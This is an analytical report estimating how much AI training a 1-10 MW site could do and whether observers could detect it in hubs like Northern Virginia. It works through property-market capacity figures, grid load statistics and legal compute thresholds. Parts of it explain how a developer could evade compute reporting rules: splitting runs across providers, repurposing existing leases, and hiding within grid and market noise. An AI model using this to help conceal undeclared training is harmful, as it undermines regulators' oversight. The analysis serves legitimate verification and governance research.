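# Could a Few Megawatts of AI Training Go Unnoticed in a Large Data-Center Hub?

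## What a few megawatts can train, and who might notice

A data center is a building that houses large numbers of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Data centers tend to cluster in hubs, which are metropolitan areas such as Northern Virginia, Dallas, Phoenix, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Singapore, where many of them stand close together and share power supplies and fiber networks. Some data centers belong to companies that fill them with their own machines. Others are colocation sites, whose owners rent space and power to tenants who bring their own computers.

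AI developers train models in data centers by running an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips, usually for weeks or months, until a model performs well. Governments have begun to attach legal duties to the largest training runs, and some researchers have proposed treaties that would cap them. Such rules work only if somebody can find out where the training happens. The biggest AI data centers are hard to miss, but in a hub, a site that draws a few megawatts would be one building, or one room in a shared building, among many that look the same. Whether that is a concern depends on how much training the site could do.

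### Power, inside and outside the computer room

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts. The largest training runs draw well above 100 MW. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) equates 100 MW with the supply of around 80,000 households, so a 5 MW site draws as much as about 4,000 homes. A "small site" here means one that draws between 1 and 10 MW in all.

"In all" matters because the computers draw only part of the power. IT power is what the computers and their network equipment draw. Facility power is what the whole building draws, including cooling, lighting and losses in the power supplies. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is facility power divided by IT power, so a PUE of 1.4 means that the building uses another 0.4 watts for every watt of IT power. Operators usually quote PUE as an annual average. The peak value is more useful for sizing a building, and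 it tends to be a little higher because hot days require more cooling. *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's account of how it estimates the size of AI data centers, assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

### From 5 megawatts to 10^25 operations

The same document gives formulas for converting power to a number of chips, and chips to computing speed. The formulas use each chip's power draw and peak speed. In Nvidia's GB200 generation, a single chip nominally draws about 1,200 watts and has a peak speed of about 5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision number format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. (Nvidia also sells these chips in pairs under the name GB200; "chip" here means one of the pair.) Epoch multiplies the chip's power draw by 1.74 to account for its share of the surrounding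 processors, memory and networking.

For a facility of 5 MW with a peak PUE of 1.4, the steps are:

1. IT power: 5 MW ÷ 1.4 = 3.57 MW.
2. IT power per chip: 1,200 W × 1.74 = 2,088 W.
3. Number of chips: 3,570,000 W ÷ 2,088 W ≈ 1,710.
4. Peak speed: 1,710 × 5 × 10^15 = 8.55 × 10^18 operations per second.
5. H100-equivalents, dividing by the 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second of Nvidia's older H100 chip: about 4,320.
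6. Useful speed, if the chips achieve 35 percent of their peak: 2.99 × 10^18 operations per second.
7. Time to 10^25 operations: 10^25 ÷ (2.99 × 10^18) ≈ 3.34 million seconds, or 39 days.

The chips would fit in 24 of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks. Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. This site would complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about five and a half weeks. If the peak PUE were 1.2, the same 5 MW would power nearly 2,000 chips and the run would take 33 days.

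The 35 percent is the least certain number in this estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and how long they wait depends on the model and the engineers' skill. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* lists measured training speeds for GB200 systems. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for every piece of text, and its best 8-bit result is 2,129 trillion operations per second per chip, or 43 percent of peak. In a 2025 industry benchmark, NVIDIA reported up to 1,960 trillion on the same model. DeepSeek-V3, which activates only a fraction of its parameters at a time, reaches 1,292 trillion. These are a vendor's tuned results on a few hundred to a few thousand chips, and a small team may get much lower speeds per chip over a long run.

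A recent public run shows how far training can fall below a chip's peak speed. On November 5, 2026, the Marin project, which develops models in the open, finished training a model on 768 GB200s. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) says that the schedule allowed about 80 days of training, and that every week the team weighed further tuning for speed against starting the run. The model has 23 billion active parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens (word fragments), according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 2.5 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). If the run took the planned 80 days, each chip delivered roughly 470 trillion useful operations per second, about 9 percent of its 8-bit peak.

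| Basis for the speed | Useful operations per second per chip (trillions) | Share of 8-bit peak | Days to 10^25 FLOP at 5 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Llama 3.1 405B | 2,129 | 43% | 32 |
| Worked example | 1,750 | 35% | 39 |
| NVIDIA, DeepSeek-V3 | 1,292 | 26% | 52 |
| NVIDIA, Qwen3 235B | 1,092 | 22% | 62 |
| Marin run, from Dial and Open Athena | about 470 | 9% | about 145 |

So "five to six weeks" is right for a competent team with well-tuned software, and five months is a reasonable estimate for a team in a hurry. Even five months should not reassure anyone who relies on size to make training visible. By Epoch's formulas, the Marin cluster needed about 1.6 MW of IT power, or 2.2 MW for a facility at a PUE of 1.4, and it got a quarter of the way to 10^25 FLOP.

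Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the 10^25 FLOP considered here, as similar in scale to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus. That is well behind today's frontier, although better training methods now get more out of the same number of operations. The 5 MW site would have about one percent of the useful speed the article gives for one of the largest data centers of late 2025. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is for much larger facilities, the site would cost about $136 million, mostly for servers and networking. That is too much for a hobbyist, but a mid-sized company or a government could easily afford it.

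### Where the law draws its lines

The figure of 10^25 FLOP comes from the EU's AI Act, whose Article 51 sets the rule for deciding which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) of the news service MLex called the threshold outdated and expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

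California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A small site could therefore add to the total for a model first trained elsewhere. "Large frontier developers" must disclose a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes these as developers that also have gross annual revenues above $500 million.

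At 35 percent of peak, the 5 MW site would reach the European threshold in 39 days and the Californian one in almost 13 months. A 10 MW site would take half as long, and a 1 MW site would need more than six months to reach even the European threshold. California's legislators seem aware that their threshold leaves a gap. According to the bill's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which may call for more legislation.

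A developer may train above either threshold if it meets the duties that apply above it. An undeclared run would break a reporting rule today, but it would break a prohibition only if a new treaty or law created one.

### Several small sites, one run

A small site may also be part of a larger training run. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates computers at several distant sites, from decentralized training, in which a community pools its computers with no central coordinator. Developers usually distribute training because it is hard to get permits and enough electricity for a very large cluster in one place. But a developer may also use what Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring, which means dividing a run among several providers so that no single provider sees enough of it to trigger a rule.

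Communication once made this impractical, because in ordinary training the chips exchange updates at every step, over links far faster than the internet. Newer methods give each site its own copy of the model, let it train alone for many steps, and then merge the accumulated changes. This sacrifices some quality, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as training with 1.5 times less compute. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites suggests that a developer would need six times as many operations for the same result.

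*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this kind over ordinary internet links. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. At most 20 participants contributed to each round, typically with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. They trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The finished model was broadly competitive with Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much data. A newer run was much smaller. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, reports that 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, which comes to about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

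Covenant-72B fell short of the European threshold by a factor of about 21, mostly because so few chips took part. Twenty groups of eight B200s need about a third of a megawatt of IT power, less than a tenth of what the 5 MW site has. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit such runs soon, and that the harder problem for volunteer networks is gathering enough computers. An organization that owns several sites of a few megawatts each has already solved that problem. Nobody has published a run of that sort at the scale of 10^25 FLOP, so its feasibility is an inference from smaller runs, though a modest one.

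### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose somebody notices a building that uses a surprising amount of electricity. It is natural to speak of having "detected" an AI training site, but at least three separate questions are in play:

- Is there a load that nobody can explain?
- Is the load AI computing?
- Is the computing part of a prohibited or unreported run?

Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help with the next. An electricity meter can show that a warehouse draws 5 MW, but not, by itself, what the power is for. Ansari notes that climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modeling can all look like AI training when measured at the power line. Nobody has published a false-positive rate for detecting training from power data. Detection improves with data from inside a cluster. Classifiers that combine power and network data with readings from the chips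 have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though in cooperative settings, where no one was trying to fool them.

Confirming that a site houses a training cluster doesn't establish whether the run complies with the law. That depends on who is training which model, how many operations the run has used so far, whether other sites are contributing, and what the developer has told the authorities. None of this is visible in the hardware, and a declared run and an undeclared one can use identical rooms of GB200s.

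An observer who sees 5 MW of new demand on a remote plot has reason to ask what is using the power. In a data-center hub, the same demand is easily explained by the presence of a new data center, so the observer may never ask whether the load is AI.

### Four observers

The public, including neighbors, journalists and independent researchers, relies on news reports, permits, company statements and satellite images. Epoch AI's database, a well-organized effort of this kind, covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. But it gives priority to large sites, and Epoch acknowledges that it misses many data centers below 100 MW, which is 20 times the size of a 5 MW site. Epoch also says that it sometimes cannot tell who uses a data center, even after a perfect analysis of the building, because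 rental deals are often secret.

An electricity company is best placed to see the load, because it knows how much power each customer requested and meters how much they use. But the customer may not be the one doing the computing. In a colocation building, the landlord usually holds the account, so the company sees a tenant's 5 MW of AI chips only as part of the building's total. The company also has little commercial reason to ask what its customers compute, as long as they pay and do not disturb the grid.

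A domestic regulator can see less at first glance but find out more, because it can legally demand records. The most useful records may already exist, since cloud companies log the types of chips each customer rents and the hours of use for billing. Ansari rates monitoring through these logs as a method regulators could deploy now. This method does not cover developers who own their chips or add up one customer's use across several providers. In practice, regulators rely on what developers report. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking reported training compute or confirming that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

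The fourth observer, a foreign verifier such as a treaty body or another country's government, has the hardest job. It can buy or collect satellite and thermal images, which reveal large sites much more readily than small ones, and it can follow trade in chips and listen to informants. It cannot order a foreign utility to hand over meter data, or enter a colocation hall abroad, unless an agreement gives it that right. If the host government is behind the site, the electricity company and the domestic regulator may be helping to hide it. Meters built into the chips could in principle count operations wherever the chips were, but no working version exists. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough.

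## What published capacity figures show for six hubs

Any of these four observers can start with market figures published by the commercial property firms that help companies find data-center space. At least once a year, these firms add up each market's capacity in megawatts and estimate how much is still free. Anyone in any country can read the headline figures, which cover all six hubs. The figures are also a natural basis for claiming that a few megawatts would go unnoticed in a place like Northern Virginia.

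A market's inventory is the capacity a firm counts as built there. Available capacity is the part of the inventory nobody has leased, and the vacancy rate is the available share of inventory, as a percentage. Net absorption is the growth in leased capacity over a period.

### The six hubs side by side

CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) gives inventory and available capacity for the three American hubs in the second quarter of 2026. The closest match for the other three is CBRE's *Global Data Center Supply Can’t Keep Up with Demand* (2026), which covers the first quarter and gives vacancy only as a percentage. The table shows those percentages converted to megawatts.

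| Hub | Inventory (MW) | Available (MW) | Vacancy | Source and date | 5 MW as share of inventory | 5 MW as share of available capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 4,496.5 | 10.8 | 0.2% | CBRE, Q2 2026 | 0.11% | 46% |
| Dallas-Fort Worth | 1,432.8 | 39.6 | 2.8% | CBRE, Q2 2026 | 0.35% | 13% |
| Frankfurt | 1,222.5 | about 61 | 5.0% | CBRE, Q1 2026 | 0.41% | 8% |
| Phoenix | 1,069.2 | 12.1 | 1.1% | CBRE, Q2 2026 | 0.47% | 41% |
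| Singapore | 821.0 | about 16 | 2.0% | CBRE, Q1 2026 | 0.61% | 30% |
| Amsterdam | 634.0 | about 60 | 9.4% | CBRE, Q1 2026 | 0.79% | 8% |

Only Northern Virginia is a multi-gigawatt market on this count. Dallas, Frankfurt and Phoenix each have between 1 and 1.5 gigawatts (GW), and Singapore and Amsterdam each have less than 1 GW. A 5 MW site would be less than 1 percent of the inventory in any of the six hubs. A 10 MW site, the top of the small-site range, would be 1.2 percent of Singapore's inventory and 1.6 percent of Amsterdam's.

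The table somewhat overstates the site's share because the 5 MW is facility power, whereas colocation tenants normally lease IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, the site would need to lease about 3.6 MW, which is 0.08 percent of Northern Virginia's inventory and 33 percent of its available capacity.

JLL, another large property firm, finds less free space than CBRE in the two European hubs. Thorpe (2026), in *EMEA data centre mid-year 2026 report*, gives JLL's second-quarter vacancy rates as 3.1 percent in Frankfurt and about 6.5 percent in Amsterdam. If those rates held for CBRE's inventory, about 38 MW would be free in Frankfurt and 41 MW in Amsterdam, and 5 MW would be about 13 percent and 12 percent of those amounts. Mixing two firms' figures is rough, but it does not change the overall result much.

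### What the counts leave out

CBRE describes its main American markets as "wholesale colocation", meaning space that landlords rent out in large blocks, so the biggest omission from its figures is the buildings that cloud companies own. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, both lease space and build their own, which JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) calls a "dual strategy".

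JLL used to publish colocation figures too, but at the end of 2025 it began including buildings that hyperscalers own. Batson (2026), in *North America Data Center Report*, warns that this change will make markets look larger. On the new basis, North America had 39 GW of capacity, of which landlords leased out 19 GW and hyperscalers owned 20 GW, so counting only leased space misses about half of the total.

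The share of capacity that hyperscalers own varies a lot from place to place. In Columbus, Ohio, Batson gives 919 MW of leased capacity and 2,622 MW of hyperscaler-owned capacity, so a colocation count would include about a quarter of the total. The hyperscaler-owned share is smaller in Europe, where two CBRE forecasts imply that it is about a third. Peck (2026) reports in *New hyperscaler capacity to outpace colocation in Europe* that CBRE expects hyperscalers to own 4.2 GW there this year. W.Media's *AI-focused colocation signings quadruple in one year across Europe* (2026) gives CBRE's forecast for the whole European market as 13 GW by the end of the year.

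The wider definition changes which hubs count as "multi-gigawatt". At the end of 2025, JLL counted 6,315 MW in Northern Virginia, 2,423 MW in Dallas and 1,653 MW in Phoenix. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) reports that Northern Virginia had grown to nearly 7 GW by mid-2026, and that developers in Dallas had completed more than 2 GW in six months. That would put Dallas above 4 GW, around three times CBRE's figure.

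Even JLL's wider count covers only leased space and hyperscalers' own buildings. It leaves out the server rooms that banks, universities and government agencies run on their own premises, as well as any site that nobody has told the firm about, which is the more serious gap for a verifier. A warehouse quietly fitted out with 5 MW of AI chips would be missing from Northern Virginia's inventory. Its capacity would equal 0.11 percent of that inventory, but this percentage only compares sizes and is not the chance that someone working through CBRE's list would find the site.

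### Totals that differ by hundreds of small sites

In mid-2025, CBRE put colocation capacity in Northern Virginia at 3,480.1 MW, according to the property news site GlobeSt, while JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025) gave 5,574 MW. The 2,094 MW difference equals about 419 sites of 5 MW each. The totals should have been close, because both firms were still publishing colocation figures at the time.

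The gap between JLL's and CBRE's totals for Northern Virginia more likely comes from what each firm counts as colocation than from hyperscaler-owned buildings, which JLL did not add until six months later. JLL's figures include "shell" space, where the landlord supplies a building and the tenant installs the electrical and cooling equipment. A hyperscaler that leases a shell runs it much as it would run its own building. In the first half of 2025, shells made up 240 MW of the 647 MW that JLL recorded as absorption in Northern Virginia, or 37 percent. If they made up the same share of inventory, removing them would leave about 3,510 MW, within one percent of CBRE's total. The match may be luck, since one half-year of leasing need not resemble the stock developers have built up over decades. But the estimate shows that this one difference in definition is large enough to produce the whole gap.

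The two firms also define absorption differently. CBRE counts the space that tenants newly occupied minus the space they vacated, and its eight main North American markets absorbed 1,456 MW in the first half of 2026. JLL counts a lease when the tenant signs it, even if the building is years from completion, and Steele puts North American absorption at 25 GW over the same six months. JLL also covers many more markets, and its totals now include owner-occupied buildings. Anyone using absorption to learn when new computers arrived in a hub would need to know which firm's figure they had. In Phoenix, JLL recorded only 10 MW of absorption in the first half of 2025, partly because tenants had signed for so much space in earlier years.

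Data from a third firm, Knight Frank, allow the comparison for all six hubs. Its *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* gives "live IT capacity" in 2025, including colocation, buildings that developers put up for a single client, and buildings that companies build for themselves. CBRE's *Northern Virginia Extends Lead as Largest U.S. Data Center Market in 2025* (2026) gives end-of-2025 figures for the American hubs. Its figures for the other three are again from the first quarter of 2026.

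| Hub | CBRE (MW) | JLL, end of 2025 (MW) | Knight Frank, 2025 (MW) | Widest gap (MW) | Gap in 5 MW sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 4,040 | 6,315 | 5,389 | 2,275 | 455 |
| Dallas-Fort Worth | 1,067 | 2,423 | 1,528 | 1,356 | 271 |
| Phoenix | 807 | 1,653 | 1,793 | 986 | 197 |
| Frankfurt | 1,223 | – | 868 | 355 | 71 |
| Singapore | 821 | – | 1,110 | 289 | 58 |
| Amsterdam | 634 | – | 582 | 52 | 10 |

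Differences in stated scope explain only some of this. JLL and Knight Frank both include buildings that hyperscalers own, but JLL's total is nearly 900 MW higher for Dallas and Knight Frank's is 140 MW higher for Phoenix. Knight Frank's definition is broader than CBRE's, but its Frankfurt total is 355 MW lower. A mismatch between IT power and facility power could account for the Frankfurt gap, since Knight Frank's 868 MW, if it is IT power, equals 1,215 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. But the same correction would raise Knight Frank's Amsterdam figure to 815 MW, far above CBRE's 634 MW.

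The figures probably also differ because each firm has to decide where a hub ends. CBRE's *Global Data Center Trends 2026* (2026) notes that developers around Frankfurt now plan projects as far as 40 kilometers away, and that those in Northern Virginia are looking south toward Richmond. JLL counts far more capacity than CBRE in Virginia but seems to count less in Europe. Thorpe gives 3.8 GW of live capacity for Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin together, while CBRE's figures for the first four alone add up to almost 3.9 GW.

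Estimates of Singapore's capacity range widely, even though it is a single city and the government rations new capacity. Caillavet (2025), in *APAC Data Centre Pipeline Grew 16% in H1 on AI-Driven Demand*, reports that the property firm Cushman & Wakefield put the city's operating capacity at about 1 GW in mid-2025, between the CBRE and Knight Frank figures. Structure Research's *Singapore 2026* (2026) measures IT power and includes hyperscalers' own buildings, so its scope is closer to Knight Frank's than to CBRE's.

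Figures from the same firm do not always agree, either. JLL's mid-2025 report gives 865 MW for Phoenix on its map and 904 MW on its Phoenix page, a difference of almost eight small sites. CBRE's *Core Data Center Markets Across the Globe Race to Increase Supply* (2025) put worldwide vacancy in the first quarter of 2025 at 6.6 percent, but a year later the firm gave 8.3 percent for the same quarter, perhaps partly because the set of markets had changed.

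The firms' clients want to know whether rents are rising and where they can find 50 MW, so an error of a few percent does them little harm. But a verifier who hoped to find a 5 MW site by subtracting all the known tenants from the total for Northern Virginia would need a total accurate to about a tenth of one percent. The figure "4,496.5" looks that accurate, but CBRE's and JLL's totals were 60 percent apart in mid-2025.

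The totals also go out of date quickly. CBRE's inventory for Northern Virginia rose by 457 MW in the first half of 2026, the equivalent of a new 5 MW site every two days, so even a perfect count would be off by that much within days. Growth is slower elsewhere, which makes a new building easier to pick out. Thorpe reports that developers completed only 16.3 MW in Amsterdam in the same six months, so a new 5 MW data center would have made up almost a third of that if JLL had counted it.

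Although the published figures disagree, the 5 MW site is less than 1 percent of every total in the two tables. It is about 0.07 percent of JLL's latest figure for Northern Virginia and 0.9 percent of Knight Frank's figure for Amsterdam, the smallest total in either table. Nobody could detect it as a change in the size of the market.

### Almost no room for a new tenant

Five megawatts looks much larger when compared with available capacity. A tenant that wanted 5 MW at once would need 46 percent of the available capacity in Northern Virginia, 41 percent in Phoenix and 13 percent in Dallas.

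The property firms JLL and CBRE agree much more closely on vacant capacity than on total inventory. In mid-2025, their inventory figures for Northern Virginia differed by 2,094 MW, but JLL counted 30 MW as vacant and CBRE's vacancy rate of 0.7 percent implied about 24 MW. This makes sense if the disputed buildings are mostly ones that a single company owns or leases whole, because such buildings rarely have space to let. Percentages based on vacant capacity therefore depend less on definitions, although they change fast. On CBRE's figures, 5 MW was about 20 percent of Northern Virginia's vacant capacity in mid-2025 and 23 percent at the end of that year.

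A newcomer's chances may be worse than even these percentages suggest. Batson says that the free capacity in North America is in small, scattered blocks, and CBRE says much the same of Singapore, where 5 MW is 30 percent of the free capacity. Northern Virginia's 10.8 MW might not include a 5 MW block. JLL's mid-2025 report warned tenants in Phoenix that options above 5 MW were scarce and that they would have to act quickly.

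So a company that wants space soon has to talk to brokers and landlords who know every vacant room in the market. It would also be a substantial customer, since 5 MW would cost roughly $800,000 a month before electricity at the average North American rents Batson gives for leases of this size. CBRE reports that data-center owners have become more selective and prefer tenants with strong credit, partly because so many of their existing tenants depend on AI. Knight Frank adds that many investors want to know who a tenant's own customers are. A new company with no track record that asked for 5 MW of densely packed AI chips would get a good deal of attention.

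This attention is commercial, though. A landlord wants to know whether the tenant will pay for ten years, and a well-funded company can show that without explaining which model it plans to train. The request itself isn't odd either. CBRE tracks rents for leases of 3 to 10 MW separately, and these rose by 8.3 percent in the first half of 2026, the fastest of any size. It also sees growing demand for urban sites of 2 to 20 MW, and Knight Frank sees more operators planning facilities of 1 to 10 MW near large cities to run finished AI models for users. This means the reference class, all the ordinary customers who look the same as the target to a given observer, is growing. A broker would remember the new tenant but would have no particular reason to suspect it.

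A tenant willing to wait would also stand out much less. Most newcomers now prelease, which means they sign for capacity in an unfinished building instead of taking vacant space. In CBRE's eight main North American markets, developers had 7,481 MW under construction in mid-2026, and tenants had already signed for 80 percent of it. A 5 MW lease would take about a third of one percent of the remaining capacity, which was a little under 1,500 MW. But preleasing involves a long wait. In March, CBRE said tenants had committed to 96 percent of the capacity due in Northern Virginia in 2026, and Steele says tenants signing now are mostly contracting for delivery in 2028. A two-year wait is a serious obstacle for a training run that takes five or six weeks, and an AI developer in a hurry would probably look elsewhere.

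The published figures do not identify these tenants, or even show that they have arrived. CBRE reports 10.8 MW of available capacity in Northern Virginia for both the first and second quarters of 2026, while its inventory figure rose from 4,182.0 to 4,496.5 MW. If both availability figures are right, tenants took on another 314.5 MW, as much as 63 small sites. The brokers and landlords who arranged those leases know the tenants' names, but an outside observer sees only that available capacity did not change.

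### A tenant that is already there

A company that already leases data-center space can switch to AI training without changing the figures in CBRE's or JLL's tables. Inventory stays the same because nobody has built anything, and available capacity and net absorption stay the same because the space was already leased.

Whether the landlord would notice depends on the equipment. CBRE says that ordinary servers once needed 3 to 10 kilowatts per rack, which air can cool, whereas today's AI servers can need 100 kilowatts and liquid cooling. The 5 MW site in the worked example would have 24 racks at nearly 150 kilowatts each. The landlord would certainly know if a bank replaced its old servers with such racks, because the bank would have to install pipes, pumps and new power equipment. CBRE says that converting an air-cooled data center can take more than six months. It also says that many of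 Singapore's older facilities were not designed for modern workloads, so conversion may be especially hard there.

A tenant that already runs AI chips, perhaps to answer customers' questions, could start a training run on the same machines by changing the software, without any building work. Such tenants are now common. Steele attributes 11 percent of tenant demand in 2026 to neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI chips, and another 7 percent to AI developers. Because neoclouds rent their chips to others, the company named on the lease may not be the one training the model, and a neocloud's customer can change without any change to the lease. Steele also describes AI companies leasing capacity from hyperscalers, and neoclouds supplying capacity to hyperscalers, which puts more companies between the landlord and the user.

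CBRE attributes Northern Virginia's recent growth mainly to cloud computing, unlike in newer hubs, where developers are building for AI training. But this describes the market as a whole. A broker's classification of a tenant as a cloud company doesn't show what the tenant runs in a particular month, since cloud companies also rent out AI chips.

Leases do not show how much power a tenant uses, either. Tenants reserve more than they need, and CBRE says that more American leases now make them pay for at least 60 to 85 percent of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not. A tenant that had reserved 5 MW and was drawing 3 MW could start training and draw nearly all 5 MW without breaching its lease or changing any property firm's figures. The extra power would still pass through the building's electricity meter.

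## What electricity meters show, from the whole grid down to one customer

The power that a small site takes from the grid passes several measuring points. The grid operator measures the load of a whole region. The local electricity company measures the load of its own territory, its substations (where high-voltage power steps down to lower voltages) and its feeders (the local lines that run from substations to customers). A meter at the edge of the property records the customer's use for billing. The site's 5 MW is a larger share of the measured load at each successive point, so the site is easier to detect from measurements taken closer to it.

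### From the region to the hub

PJM, the grid operator for Northern Virginia, serves 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. Just before 8 a.m. on July 22, 2026, its load was 99,984 MW. A 5 MW site would be 0.005 percent of that. PJM's forecasts of hourly demand were off by an average of 1.60 percent in July 2026, according to *System Operations Report* (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026). At a load of 100,000 MW, that is an error of 1,600 MW, equal to 320 such sites, so PJM would not go looking for another 5 MW. Weather caused most of the largest errors that month. On July 15 and 16, for example, cool and smoky conditions held demand well below the forecast.

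PJM's Dominion zone covers Northern Virginia and much of the rest of the state. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes the zone's hourly load, so anyone can look for a change in it. The load peaked at 25,413 MW in the winter of 2025–26, according to EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026). The zone's data centers alone peaked at 5,563 MW in July 2025, according to PJM (2026). Five megawatts is 0.02 percent of the zone's peak and 0.09 percent of its data-center peak.

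### How long a 5 MW step takes to show

An observer can make up for the small size of a load by watching for longer. Suppose the observer compares the average load in the n hours before a certain date with the average in the n hours after it. Weather, season and time of day explain most of the variation from hour to hour. Call the typical size of the unexplained remainder σ. Averaging over n independent hours shrinks this noise to σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a step of size s to stand out by k standard errors, the observer needs

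n = 2(kσ/s)²

hours on each side of the date. Three standard errors is a common bar, because chance alone would produce a larger difference only about once in 370 comparisons.

If σ is 50 MW, detecting a 5 MW step takes 2 × (3 × 50 ÷ 5)² = 1,800 hours, or 75 days, of data on each side of the step. That is longer than the 39 days the site needs to reach 10^25 FLOP. The 50 MW figure is only an illustration, and published forecast errors are much larger. *Hourly Electricity Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wu, Walter and Giacomoni, 2024) compared PJM's working forecasts with newer methods between April 2023 and May 2024. The typical hourly error was 1,267 to 1,909 MW for all of PJM and 243 to 407 MW for what appears to be the Dominion zone, depending on the method and how far ahead the forecast was made.

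| Load | σ (MW) | Hours needed on each side | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 50 | 1,800 | 75 days |
| Dominion zone, smallest error | 243 | about 42,500 | 4.9 years |
| Dominion zone, largest error | 407 | about 119,000 | 13.6 years |
| All of PJM, smallest error | 1,267 | about 1.16 million | 132 years |

These times are rough estimates. An analyst studying past data who knows the actual weather should do better than a forecaster. PJM also has better data than the public, because Dominion Energy gives it past hourly sales to data centers. Data centers draw fairly steady power, so σ for those sales may be much closer to 50 MW than to 243 MW.

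The formula assumes that each hour's error is independent of the last, but a heat wave can push load above the forecast for days. If each hour's error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous hour's, 19 hours of data provide only about as much information as one independent hour. The models that Wu and colleagues tested also use the previous day's load as an input, so their forecasts would include a steady new 5 MW load within a day or so. To detect the increase, an observer would have to leave that input out and accept larger errors.

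Growth is a bigger obstacle than noise, because averaging does not remove it. Dominion Energy's *2025 20-Year Data Center Forecast* (2025) lists data-center demand of 3,584 MW for 2024 and forecasts 4,149 MW for 2025, an increase of about 1.55 MW a day. Leased capacity grew faster, by about 3.6 MW a day in the first half of 2025, based on JLL's figures for net absorption. At the slower rate of 1.55 MW a day, average load would rise by 116 MW from one 75-day period to the next, even without the small site.

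The observer could subtract the expected growth, but an error of just over 4 percent in the growth rate would be as large as the site's entire load. Forecasters make much larger errors. PJM had expected data centers in the Dominion zone to peak at 4,970 MW in July 2025, but the actual peak was 593 MW higher, a difference equal to the load of 119 small sites. Growth is also uneven. Dominion Energy expected an unusually large increase in 2026, when new transmission equipment would remove a bottleneck in Loudoun County, the center of the hub.

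### The morning 3,800 MW left the grid

The hub's load can also change suddenly by far more than a small site draws. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia pulled loose from its fitting and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment cut off the line as designed, but many data centers responded by switching to backup power. According to PJM, data centers first took 2,970 MW off the grid. The resulting rise in voltage led others to disconnect another 1,099 MW.

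In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) puts the overall loss of load at about 3,800 MW and calls it the largest such event PJM has experienced. PJM's total load fell by 3.8 percent, according to Utility Dive's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026), and operators needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits.

The July 2026 loss equaled the load of 760 small sites of 5 MW each. Customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes, and in that time they could have drawn as much as 1,900 megawatt-hours less than usual, about what one small site uses in 16 days. A small site that started up or shut down that morning would have left no visible trace in the zone's total. Smaller losses are fairly common. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) counts four in Northern Virginia between July 2024 and June 2025, each of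 about 540 to 1,800 MW, so even the smallest equaled more than 100 small sites.

### Substations, feeders and nearby homes

The step is much easier to detect closer to the site. Because n depends on the square of σ, cutting the noise by a factor of 10 cuts the time by a factor of 100. If the unexplained variation at a substation is 5 MW, a 5 MW step shows up after 18 hours. On a feeder that serves homes and shops, σ might be 0.5 MW, and a single hourly reading would be enough. Both values of σ are illustrative, but even if the true values were three times as high, the step would show within a week.

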